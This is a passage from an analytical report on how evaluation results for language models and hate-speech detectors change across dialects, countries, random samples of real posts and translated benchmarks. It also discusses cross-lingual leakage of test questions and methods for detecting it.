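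Scores fell by an average of 1.3% on knowledge tests and 4.7% on reasoning tests with the regional dialects, and by 10.9% and 22.6% with learner's English. For example, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics problems fell from 96.1 to 94.0 in the regional dialects.

The average drops for regional dialects are small enough for rewriting errors to matter. When people checked a sample of the rewrites that the second model had accepted, they judged that about 16% had changed the meaning. Not every such change affects the answer, but a few damaged questions in a hundred could account for a drop of one or two points.

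The largest drops were on WinoGrande, in which a model reads a sentence and chooses which of two people or things fits a gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1 to 79.4 when the text was rewritten in regional dialects and to 44.6 in basic learner's English. Guessing would score about 50, so difficulty with the English alone should not produce a score below that. The rewriting may have removed or reversed some of the clues, because the test depends on small grammatical details that the rewriting alters, or the model may have declined to choose.

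Different rewriting methods can produce very different results for the same dialect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, model scores in *Trans-EnV* changed by less than two points when the questions were rewritten in African-American English, and one model improved. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) also converted MMLU questions into African-American English and found average drops of 15.5% in the social sciences and 18.2% in the humanities. The models and the questions selected also differed, but the gap is too wide to safely quote any one figure as the dialect's effect on scores.

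Recognising a dialect is a separate skill from answering questions in it. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify varieties such as Nigerian or Philippine English, and argues that such models cannot reliably understand users who speak them. The small drops in *Trans-EnV* suggest otherwise, at least for exam questions, where a model may not need to know that a sentence is Welsh English to solve the arithmetic problem in it.

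Rewritten text still helps researchers trace a known weakness to a grammatical feature, because they can switch one rule on and off. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends tools of this kind because they are based on linguistic data and their makers have tested them with speakers, but it warns that Multi-VALUE is not perfect. Comparing rewritten text with real conversations is a stronger test. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes M-MD3, a collection that combines natural American and Indian English dialogues with rewritten versions. Models did consistently worse on the Indian English.

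### The same posts labelled in several countries

Researchers can keep the text constant by having people in several countries label the same posts. Lee and colleagues did this for hate speech in five countries, taking the majority label of five people in each. All five countries' labels matched on 56.2% of posts, and four of the five matched on another 25.5%.

Much of this disagreement would exist without any national differences. Labels from the team's random groups, which mixed annotators from all five countries, matched on about 81% of posts, while labels from two different countries matched on 78.8% on average. Separating annotators by country therefore reduced agreement by only about two percentage points on average, though by seven for Singapore and South Africa. Labels from Australia and Britain matched more often than those from the random groups.

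The team also recruited annotators through different websites, using one for Australians, Britons and South Africans, a second for Americans and a third for Singaporeans. Some of the difference between the Singaporeans and the others could reflect the kind of people who use the third site.

The team then compared the labels with the answers of several language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts, the British on 79.7%, the South African and Australian on 78.0% and the Singaporean on 74.7%. The gap remained on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, which should have the clearest labels. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of these American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones, so careless labelling in Singapore is an unlikely explanation. GPT-3.5, however, matched the British labels best, at 72.5%, compared with 70.6% for the American ones.

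Changing only the answer key can change a model's score. Suppose a model classifies ten posts, and people in countries A and B label the same ten.

| Posts | Model's answer | Label in A | Label in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Hate | Hate | Hate |
| 3 and 4 | Hate | Hate | Not hate |
| 5 | Not hate | Hate | Hate |
| 6 to 10 | Not hate | Not hate | Not hate |

Against A's labels, the model is right on nine of the ten posts. Its precision is 4/4 and its recall 4/5, so its F1 is 0.89. Against B's labels, it is right on seven. Its precision is 2/4 and its recall 2/3, so its F1 is 0.57. The model's answers are the same both times, and the two countries' labels match on eight of the ten posts.

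Disagreement between keys also limits how well any model can do. If two keys agree on a share a of the posts, a single answer to each of the other posts can match only one of them. The model's average accuracy across the two keys can therefore be at most

a + (1 − a)/2

For Singapore and South Africa, where a is 0.74, the limit is 87%. A detector that matched 95% of the South African labels could match at most 79% of the Singaporean ones.

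The same reasoning applies to all five countries. In the 18.3% of posts where fewer than four countries agreed, the split must have been three to two. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have an average accuracy of 0.562 + 0.255 × 0.8 + 0.183 × 0.6, or about 88%. GPT-4 averaged 78.2%, so roughly half of its shortfall from 100% was unavoidable with one answer per post.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) extended this design to 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 comments from a collection of 4,554, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. The team chose comments likely to cause disagreement.

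Agreement was low both within regions (0.09 to 0.14) and between each region and the others (0.09 to 0.11), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sub-Saharan Africans agreed with one another 1.36 times as much as with outsiders, and North Americans 1.31 times as much. People in the region that includes China agreed with outsiders as much as with one another (a ratio of 1.00). Region mattered, but a person's region would have been a poor guide to their answer.

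Western regions sometimes disagreed with each other and agreed with non-Western ones. For a comment that mocked transgender athletes and blamed feminism, majorities in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian groups chose "offensive", while majorities in the Indian, Chinese, sub-Saharan African and Western European groups did not. North America and Western Europe also disagreed about a comment on abortion, same-sex marriage and God's law. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. Some comments had as few as three raters per region, so one person could change a region's majority, and some of these splits are probably due to chance.

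Raters outside the West were also less likely to say that they did not understand a comment. They chose that option 2% to 4% of the time, compared with about 6% in North America, Western Europe and Oceania. The team discarded these answers, so it removed a larger share of Western ratings. Low rates of "I don't understand" do not prove better understanding, because a rater who guesses instead of admitting confusion still adds a label.

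### When no single answer key is right

Some disagreements between countries do have a right answer. A person who doesn't know what the EFF is lacks a fact needed to judge the post about it, so their label is not an equally valid reading. Better background information would remove disagreements of this kind, but people who know all the same facts can still differ over whether a joke about religion is hateful. Davani and colleagues say they do not treat any cultural group's labels as more correct than another's.

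A detector for one country can still use one answer key, with labels from people who live there. A global platform may also have good reasons to apply the same rule everywhere. Davani and colleagues note that one group's greater tendency to find content offensive does not by itself mean that moderation policy should differ for that group. A benchmark for a platform with one rule should measure how well a detector follows that written rule, using labels from annotators who have learned it, not from national samples of people who apply their own judgement.

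For other purposes, Hartmann's team recommends a toxicity score that reflects how many people agree, along with records of how the answers differ between groups. The records are necessary because the score can hide those differences. Suppose 25 annotators, five from each of five countries, judge a post and 10 call it hateful, giving a score of 40%. If two annotators in every country called it hateful, the post is contested everywhere. If all five annotators in two countries called it hateful and nobody in the other three did, a single decision will be wrong for one set of countries.

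A model that gave country-specific answers could, in principle, exceed the 88% limit. Lee's team tried the simplest version of this by asking GPT-4 whether each post was hateful in a named country. Naming Singapore lowered GPT-4's match with Singapore's labels from 74.7% to 73.3%. For every country named, the answers changed on only 6.5% to 8% of posts, so the name alone did not enable the model to judge posts as people there would. The team suggested that background information about the country might work better but did not test it.

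## Performance on random samples of real posts

The posts in these labelling experiments were unusual. Davani's team chose comments that people were likely to dispute, and makers of hate-speech benchmarks search for posts that are likely to be hateful. A detector on a working platform has to judge every post, and nearly all posts are harmless. The most direct way to learn how well it would do there is to have people label a random sample of posts and score the detector against those labels.

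### How enrichment changes a test

A benchmark built by searching for hateful posts contains a larger share of them than a random sample does, so a detector's precision is higher on the benchmark, as the earlier calculation for India and Kenya showed. The table adds the number of posts involved in samples of 10,000, for a detector that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others in any sample.

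| Posts | Prevalence | Hateful posts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical English benchmark | 30% | 2,400 | 140 | 94% |
| Random Indian tweets | 1.7% | 136 | 197 | 41% |
| Random Kenyan tweets | 0.2% | 16 | 200 | 7% |

To reach a precision of 50% in Kenya, this detector would have to cut its false alarms from 2% of harmless posts to 0.16%.

How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged posts. If the platform deletes them automatically, Kenyan users lose about 12 harmless posts for every hateful one. If moderators check them first, they read 216 posts in Kenya and 333 in India, so Kenya needs less work despite its lower precision.

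Enrichment also changes which harmless posts a benchmark contains. They usually come from the same searches as the hateful ones, so they contain similar words and are hard to tell apart from hate. Random harmless posts are mostly small talk, and a detector may well have a lower false-alarm rate on them. But there are so many of them that even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correctly flagged hateful posts.

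### One day on Twitter

HateDay draws on all the tweets people posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million from 40 million users. Tonneau and colleagues removed retweets, then drew 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya), 240,000 in all.

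Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was used. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are neutral, so they could agree this often without reliably identifying the hateful or offensive ones.

The annotators for India, Nigeria and Kenya were citizens of those countries. The annotators for the language samples represented the places where each language is spoken less evenly. All three annotators for Spanish came from Mexico, although they judged tweets from the whole Spanish-speaking world, while those for English were an American, a Nigerian and a German.

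The team then ran the same detectors on existing academic datasets, on HateDay, and on HateCheck, a set of hand-written examples that each test a known difficulty. For each language or country, it tested up to five of the most downloaded free detectors. It also tested two small general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, and Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, using its score for attacks on identity.

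Averaged over all these detectors, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2 out of 100 on HateCheck, 40 on the academic datasets and 9.4 on HateDay. No detector had both precision and recall above 50% on the random tweets in any language or country.

Differences in prevalence account for much of the fall. A program that ranked posts at random would score about 31 on English academic datasets and 0.4 on English HateDay tweets. Perspective scored 53 or 59 on the academic datasets (the paper gives both figures) and 10.1 on the HateDay tweets. A score of 10.1 is poor for deleting posts automatically, but it is about 25 times the random score.

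The ranking of the detectors also changed. A change in prevalence can cause this, as in the earlier example of two systems for detecting depression, but it is probably not the only cause here.

| Language | Detector | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | Free detector | 90.2 | 3.5 |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5 | 11.1 |
| Spanish | Best free detector on academic data | 72.6 | 8.2 |
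| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9 | 34.1 |

For Indonesian and Spanish, the detector with the higher academic score did worse on real tweets. One possible reason is that the academic test included posts that some of the free detectors had been trained on, since they were trained on academic datasets and the test combined all the datasets the team could find. Tonneau and colleagues suggest another reason: Jigsaw designed Perspective to work on unfamiliar text.

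The errors near the top of the rankings were similar across languages. On average, about a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector ranked as most hateful were offensive but attacked no group. Other errors were tweets that quoted someone else's hate speech, or replies that made no sense without the tweet they answered.

### European and other languages

The best detector's score for each language averaged 23.1 across the five European languages and 9.3 across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English doesn't fit this regional pattern, as its best score was 10.1, slightly below Arabic (10.2) and Indonesian (11.1). French (37.7) and Spanish (34.1) raised the European average, and Turkish (6.5), which Perspective doesn't officially support, lowered the other average.

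The academic datasets contain 590,142 labelled posts in English and 18,071 in French. Across the 12 languages and countries, Tonneau and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of labelled posts and the best score on HateDay. The correlation was −0.47, so if anything, more training data went with lower scores.

The score correlated strongly (0.76) with how closely the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those in random tweets. In two-thirds of the languages and countries, political hate was much more common in the tweets than in the datasets. It was also over-represented among the tweets that the best detectors missed.

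This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. It rests on only twelve data points, and the best detector was usually Perspective. Jigsaw built Perspective on its own data, so the contents of the academic datasets can't have affected it directly, although Jigsaw's data may have similar gaps.

### Four countries that tweet in English

Most English hate-speech data come from the United States, so if training on a country's data is what matters, American tweets should be the easiest to classify.

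| Country | Hateful tweets | Perspective | Best free detector chosen for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9 | 7.8 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6 | 30.9 |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1 | None found |

The best scores were 42.9 for India, 30.9 for Nigeria, 12.3 for the United States and 9.1 for Kenya. Using American data did not lead to higher scores on American tweets. On academic datasets, Perspective scored 61.9 on Indian posts and about the same on American ones, so those tests did not show the 30-point gap between the two countries found in the random samples.

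India's higher prevalence explains much of that difference. If a detector works equally well in two countries, the odds that a flagged post is hateful are proportional to the odds that any given post is hateful. Perspective's average precision of 42.9 in India, treated as a single precision, gives odds of 0.429/0.571, or 0.75. At American prevalence, the odds would fall to about 0.22, a precision of 18%. At Kenyan prevalence, the precision would be 8%. Average precision combines many cut-offs, so the true converted scores would be at least this high.

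The actual Kenyan score of 9.1 is therefore close to what Perspective would get if it handled Kenyan and Indian tweets equally well. The American score of 12.3 is a little lower than expected. Both comparisons are imprecise, because the margins of error are ±5.8 points for India, ±3.4 for the United States and ±6.1 for Kenya.

One reason for the American shortfall may be political hate, which is common in American tweets and which detectors often miss. In India, 41% of the hate was religious, and in most of the 12 samples the best detector missed religious hate less often than other hate. Ghosh and colleagues found that Perspective gave higher scores to sentences containing the words "muslim" and "hindu", even harmless ones. Such a bias could raise the average precision for India by pushing anti-Muslim tweets to the top of the ranking, while also causing more false alarms for Indians who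 write harmlessly about religion.

The local detector beat Perspective by 22 points in Nigeria, but Perspective beat the best local detector by 35 points in India. The Nigerian detector was trained on Nigerian tweets that people had labelled for hate speech, and HateDay's labelling instructions were partly based on the ones used for those tweets. In India, being local did not make up for differences in task and language. The detectors there were trained to find abusive language, a broader category than hate speech, and four of the five were for posts in Kannada, Marathi, Bengali or Tamil, although most Indian tweets in the sample were in English.

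All these scores describe one day, one platform and detectors that were available in August 2024. An election or a riot could change the targets of hate within a week. The team kept only languages that already had a hate-speech dataset, so Japanese, the language of a fifth of all tweets, is missing. The numbers of hateful tweets are also small, from 31 in the Kenyan sample to 430 in the Indian one. (The Indian figure would be 2.15% of 20,000 tweets, which doesn't match the 1.7% reported elsewhere in the paper.)

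### New labels and a stronger model

In 2026, Tonneau and colleagues enlarged each random sample to 30,000 tweets from the same day and labelled them by Twitter's own policy, which left out political hate. They tested mostly the same detectors as before.

| Country | Hateful, HateDay | Best score | Hateful, 2026 labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9 | 0.56% | 28 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9 | 0.17% | 5 |
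| United States | 0.5% | 12.3 | 0.17% | 7 |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.20% | 10 |

Under the new labels, prevalence was nearly the same in Nigeria, the United States and Kenya, so their scores are easier to compare. They range from 5 to 10, with the United States in the middle. India still had the highest score, and hate was about three times as prevalent there as in the other countries.

The Nigerian result changed most. Perspective was now the best detector there with a score of 5, so the local detector's score must have fallen from 30.9 to 5 or less. Lower prevalence can explain only part of this fall. The local detector's lead in HateDay seems to have depended on labels that followed nearly the same instructions as its training data. The earlier comparison of two versions of XLM-T on Nigerian tweets has the same weakness, because one team wrote the instructions for both the Nigerian training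 posts and the random test. Some of the 22-point advantage of Nigerian training data may therefore come from shared labelling rules.

The new labels also depend on who the annotators are. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators averaged 0.57 in the four country samples and was 0.42 in the worldwide English sample. The worldwide tweets may be harder to judge, but people from one country may also interpret its posts more similarly than a mixed group interprets posts from around the world. One member of the team then reviewed every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful and corrected some labels. This made the standard more consistent across countries, but it relied on one person's reading of Kenyan and Indian tweets.

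The very low precision of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in the 2026 study may be partly due to its instructions, which defined hate speech as including "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators were looking for direct attacks or incitement to violence. GPT-5.1 also had to judge each tweet without any examples, and the test did not include stronger models released since.

Conventional detectors did better at ranking tweets than at classifying them. In a typical language, about half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets that the best detector scored highest. At the study's average prevalence of 0.29%, moderators who read that 3.2% would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22. That rate is far too low for automatic deletion but could be useful to human reviewers.

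### Moderation on working platforms

HateDay can't measure how well a platform moderates, because platforms also use private detectors, user reports and account histories. One way to study moderation from outside is to check which posts disappear. Tonneau and colleagues looked up their tweets again five months after they were posted, and 20.4% of the hateful tweets in the eight language samples were gone.

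| Country | Hateful tweets | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| India | 167 | 32 (19.2%) |
| United States | 52 | 8 (15.4%) |
| Kenya | 59 | 6 (10.2%) |
| Nigeria | 51 | 4 (7.8%) |

Hateful tweets disappeared about twice as often in the United States as in Nigeria, but the counts were only eight and four. The study could reliably detect only gaps of 16 percentage points or more between countries. The counts also include tweets that users deleted themselves, so they overstate what Twitter removed.

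A better measure is whether hateful tweets disappeared more often than similar harmless ones. Across the four countries the difference was 5.5 percentage points, and without India it was 1.3, which could be chance. Twitter had therefore done little about hate speech in the United States either. It was able to act against other harmful content, since scams in the language samples were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. Elon Musk bought the company during the five months, but the team thinks the earlier management was mainly responsible, because it stayed in charge for the first month or so and left even openly violent tweets online.

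Staffing gives clearer evidence of a difference between languages. The team simulated a system in which a detector ranks tweets and moderators read the top ones, using the moderator numbers X reported in 2023. That workforce could substantially reduce how much hate people see in English, French and German, but would have almost no effect in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. German would need about 1,000 moderators for a high level of protection and Arabic at least ten times as many, because there are more Arabic tweets and the detectors rank them less accurately. X published its moderator numbers under a European Union law, so they may omit some staff who work on other regions. The simulation also assumes that three people read every flagged tweet, which is probably more than platforms require.

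The Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) describes interviews with moderators, company staff and users, and a survey of 562 frequent social-media users in ten countries.

Moderators often judged posts from countries they didn't know. Companies gave Tunisian moderators posts from the Gulf, in a dialect they knew less well. Kenyans reviewed most of the Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania, because contractors often hired only local people, mainly to avoid visa and immigration complications. Some Tamil posts reached moderators as machine translations into English, with no note of the original language. Workers reported quotas of 700 to 1,000 items a day, which would leave little time to look up an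 unfamiliar word.

The moderation rules had similar problems. Former Quechua moderators said their policy had been translated from English to Spanish and then to Quechua, and that some harmful Quechua terms stayed online because they had no Spanish equivalent in the rules. Tamil users said platforms ignored caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not mention caste. A detector trained on these moderators' decisions would learn their mistakes, and a test based on the same decisions would count those mistakes as correct.

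TikTok has tried local rules instead. Its moderators told Elswah and colleagues that videos about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, could stay up if they came from Kenya but had to come down if they came from Tanzania. A benchmark for that rule would need the country of every video, because the correct label for the same Kiswahili sentence depends on where it was posted. But moderators forgot which rule belonged to which region, and rules that follow national norms can silence people who want to challenge those norms, for example on women's rights.

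JamiiForums, a Tanzanian site with about three million users, has people moderate posts from their own country and relies less on automated tools. Elswah and colleagues report that its users were largely satisfied, but doubt that the method would work on a much larger platform.

In the survey, 41% of users said a platform had removed or restricted their posts. The share was 58% for Tamil users, 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili. These figures are weak evidence of regional bias because the survey included nobody from the United States or Europe for comparison, and some of the posts may have broken the rules. Kiswahili users most often gave that as the reason. A low rate may also mean that a platform does little moderation in that language. Some Quechua speakers said they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because moderators often missed it.

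The interviews provide less information about automated detectors. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages, and report that moderation systems struggle with these languages. According to Thakur, in *New CDT research report*, the centre's researchers in the Maghrebi study blamed inaccurate detectors on too little training data in the dialects and a lack of diversity in the teams that build the detectors. Users also mix languages and disguise words to get past the filters, for example by writing "unalive" for suicide.

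These accounts cover likely causes of error but not how often errors happen. Measuring the error rate would require a random sample of a platform's posts, its detectors' decisions on them, and labels from people in each country. Tonneau's team had the sample and the labels but not the detectors' decisions, and companies' transparency reports leave out detailed performance figures.

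## Translating English tests into other languages

Collecting and labelling posts in every country is slow and expensive. A cheaper way to cover more languages is to translate an existing English test, keeping its questions and answers. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that, in the tests they surveyed, 56% of the dataset-language pairs were translated from English, 36% were written by native authors, and 8% were partly adapted, with some content changed to suit the place.

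Translation looks less common when each dataset is counted once, because one translated dataset can cover dozens of languages. Counted this way, 35% of the 242 datasets were translated from English and 53% were written from scratch. Languages with the fewest digital resources depend most on translation. Native authors wrote the data for only about 20% of their dataset-language pairs, compared with about 40% for the languages with the most resources.

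### What translation keeps constant

If a model scores 90% on an English test and 80% on an unrelated Swahili one, the Swahili questions may simply be harder. With a translated test, the model answers the same questions in both languages. The difference between its scores is then

(b − c) / n

where b is the number of questions it gets right only in English, c is the number it gets right only in Swahili, and n is the total.

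Suppose a model answers 225 of 250 questions correctly in English and 220 of 250 in Swahili, a gap of two percentage points. If the two tests used different questions, the margin of error on that gap would be about 5.5 points either way. If they used the same questions in translation, and the model answered 10 correctly only in English and 5 only in Swahili, the margin would be about 3 points.

Faisal and colleagues defend MLQA, one of the question-answering benchmarks in their survey, as very useful for comparing models across languages because it includes English questions translated into six other languages. But they argue that nobody should use it to estimate how useful a system would be to German speakers, because the questions still reflect the topics of the English dataset.

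Comparisons between languages depend on the translation. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) notes that awkward wording or culturally unsuitable content can change a model's score even when its language ability is the same. Translation can also make a test easier. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), which examines Chinese versions of English benchmarks, warns that models may pick up English cues that survive translation.

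### Questions that depend on a place

MMLU is probably the most widely translated English test, with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Some subjects, such as American history and law, are specific to one country. A Yoruba translation of the law questions tests whether a model knows American law and can read about it in Yoruba.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such questions are in a sample of 2,850, with 50 from each subject. At least three people read each question in English and decided whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. The team classed a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its readers chose the same one of these categories. By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive and the other 2,058 were "culturally agnostic".

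| Subject group | Questions sampled | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 68% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 2% |
| Other | 100 | 64% |

Most of the sensitive questions relied on Western knowledge. Among those tied to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Among those tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African culture. About three-quarters of the Western-culture questions were about the United States. Roughly a quarter of the whole sample therefore required Western knowledge.

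A question that requires Western knowledge can still be a good question for people elsewhere. The annotators classed more than 80% of the philosophy questions as sensitive, but a philosophy student in Seoul may well study the same European philosophers. A question about American tax rules is harder to justify in a Korean test. The annotators recorded what knowledge a question needs but did not record how many people in each country have it.

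Singh's team then ranked 14 models from 2024 on the whole sample and on each of the two sets. On average across languages, 3.4 models ranked differently on the culturally agnostic questions than on the whole sample, and 5.7 did on the culturally sensitive ones. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, ranked three places lower on the sensitive questions in French, German and Spanish. The team concluded that a translated MMLU score is not enough to measure multilingual progress.

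Part of this difference is arithmetic. A model's score on the whole sample, S, is a weighted average of its scores on the sensitive questions, C, and the agnostic ones, A:

S = 0.28C + 0.72A

Subtracting S from each of the two scores gives

C − S = 0.72(C − A)  and  A − S = −0.28(C − A)

The score on the sensitive questions is always about 2.6 times as far from the overall score as the score on the agnostic ones, because there are about 2.6 times as many agnostic questions. The same would be true if the team had divided the questions at random into groups of these sizes, and the smaller group would also have the larger sampling error. Singh and colleagues also built a smaller test with 200 questions of each kind, and report that rankings still varied more on the sensitive ones. That comparison is fairer, but 200 questions are too few to separate models of similar ability.

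The two sets also differ in subject. Models in every size group scored higher on the sensitive questions, by 5.2 points for the large models, although these questions seem to demand more. This is probably because most of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models did better, while 45% of the agnostic questions are in science, technology and mathematics. With equal numbers of each kind, the sensitive questions were harder.

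Translation quality also affected the scores. The team began with Google Translate, and its reviewers edited 36.9% of the translations they checked. In French, models generally did better on human translations than machine translations. But in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine translations, perhaps because much of the Yoruba text they learned from was itself machine-translated. A machine-translated test could therefore overstate how well a model understands what Yoruba speakers write.

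More recent work supports separating questions about general school subjects from questions about local facts. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) tested 29 models on machine-translated MMLU questions and on six benchmarks written in Nordic and Baltic languages. It measured how much a model's translated score helped predict its native score, after accounting for the model's size and language proficiency. For Skolprov, a test that overlaps with MMLU's school subjects, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models. For SwedishFacts, which covers facts specific to Sweden, it added nothing statistically significant. SwedishFacts was the only test with open-ended answers, so the format may have contributed to this result.

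### Training on translated questions

Developers also translate training data. Faisal and colleagues repeated their Telugu comparison in other languages of TyDi-QA, whose questions people wrote separately in each language. For each language, they compared a model trained on TyDi-QA's own training questions with one trained on SQuAD and machine translations of it. The table gives F1 scores for six of the languages.

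| Language | European names: translated training | European names: native training | Asian names: translated training | Asian names: native training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 63.7 | 77.3 | 45.9 | 77.9 |
| Swahili | 80.3 | 88.9 | 64.1 | 83.4 |
| Russian | 65.1 | 80.1 | 59.6 | 79.1 |
| Arabic | 65.2 | 79.0 | 74.5 | 82.6 |
| Bengali | 60.0 | 79.6 | 71.0 | 79.5 |
| Finnish | 73.4 | 81.0 | 86.2 | 88.9 |

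The natively trained model did better in every case, but the size of its lead doesn't follow a simple regional pattern. Its lead was larger for Asian names in Telugu, Swahili and Russian, and larger for European names in Arabic, Bengali and Finnish. Telugu is the most extreme case, and a shortage of Asian names in SQuAD can't fully explain it, because the natively trained Telugu model also led by 31 points on questions with names from the Americas, which SQuAD covers well.

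Some of the native TyDi-QA model's lead is unrelated to translation, because its training and test questions came from the same project. On English questions, where SQuAD needed no translation, the TyDi-QA model still led by 14.5 points for European names and 7.3 points for names from the Americas.

Faisal's team also measured how unevenly each model performed across world regions, using the standard deviation of its regional scores. The model trained on translations was more uneven in five of the six languages reported, but in English and Finnish the difference was less than half a point. The difference was largest in Bengali, where the standard deviation was 36.4 with translated training data and 10.2 with native data. Much of that difference comes from Oceania, where the model trained on translations scored 0 and the other scored 100, almost certainly on very few questions. Without Oceania,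 the standard deviations would be about 17 and 10.

The experiment is good evidence that native questions make better training data for a native test, but weaker evidence that translated data are worse for some regions than for others.

### Arithmetic, the best case for translation

Translating a test is easiest to justify when the right answers are the same everywhere. The Multilingual Grade School Math benchmark (MGSM) consists of 250 English arithmetic problems that professionals translated into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google found that models still seemed much weaker outside English. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French, although French has far more training text than Swahili.

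The team found two causes that had little to do with the models. The first was the program that read the answers. It treated a full stop as a decimal point, as in English, so if a model wrote two thousand as "2.000" in French, the program recorded 2. It also failed to match answers in Bengali numerals, which Google's Gemma models often used.

The second problem was mistranslation. In one question a glass costs $5, "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". The German version gave the discount to every glass after the first. Ten glasses cost 5 × $5 + 5 × $3 = $40 in English but $5 + 9 × $3 = $32 in German, so a model that read the German correctly would be marked wrong. Another German question asked how many girls were in the girl scouts instead of how many were not.

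| Model and language | Original test | Answers read correctly | Questions corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 81.2% | 81.2% | 85.2% |

After both corrections, GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. The scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied by at most two points across all 11 languages. Smaller models still had a real gap. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili.

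Correcting the questions may have removed some real difficulty along with the errors. When most strong models failed a translated question, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, then checked whether models could solve it. If they couldn't, the team tried again or reworded the English original. This favours wording that is easy for models, whether or not a native speaker would choose it. Correcting the answer reader doesn't have this problem, and it accounts for 10 of the 18.4 points GPT-5 gained in French.

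The strongest models now score so close to 100% on MGSM that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Peter and colleagues warn that harder tests might still reveal large gaps between languages.

### Leaked test questions

Models learn from internet text, which often includes published tests and their answers. A model that has seen a question in English can therefore appear fluent in the language of its translation. The correct answer is usually the same letter or number in both languages, so the model only has to understand enough of the translation to recognise the question. In the glasses problem, a model that remembered the English answer would be marked correct in German, while one that followed the German text would be marked wrong.

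*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) cites research in which models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages. Most direct experiments have tested the opposite direction, from other languages into English. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), Yao, Zhuang and colleagues trained copies of two models on translated test questions and then tested them on the English originals. Llama 3's score on English MMLU rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish version, but only to 65.3% after training on the German one. Training on the English questions raised the score to 98.0%.

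Abbas's team got similar results in 2026 with four small models and Arabic translations. The models' English MMLU scores rose by 3 to 11 points. Both experiments show that answers learned in one language can carry over to another, but neither shows how much leaked English questions have raised commercial models' scores on translated tests.

These leaks are hard to detect because a question and its translation share almost no words. Yao and colleagues tried a check that measures how much of a question's exact wording a model can reproduce. The Llama copy trained on English questions scored 73%, the untouched model 10% and the copy trained on Spanish 2.4%, so the check would not have flagged the Spanish-trained copy.

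For its own check, the team replaced the wrong options in each question with right answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the question, since the new options are often unrelated to it. The untouched model's score rose from 63.8% to 90.1%. The Spanish-trained copy's score fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, probably because it had memorized every option as a correct answer.

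Uppadhyay and colleagues used two other methods to check multilingual tests for leaks in seven openly available models. The first compares a model's results on each original item with its results on nine paraphrases, and flags the model in any language where it does significantly better on the originals. The second is a quiz in which the model must pick the original wording from five options: the original, three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of these". Guessing would score 20%.

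| Test | Released | Model-language pairs flagged | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 2019 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 2022 | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (MGSM in African languages) | 2024 | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| Global MMLU | 2024 | 1.7% | 17.5% |

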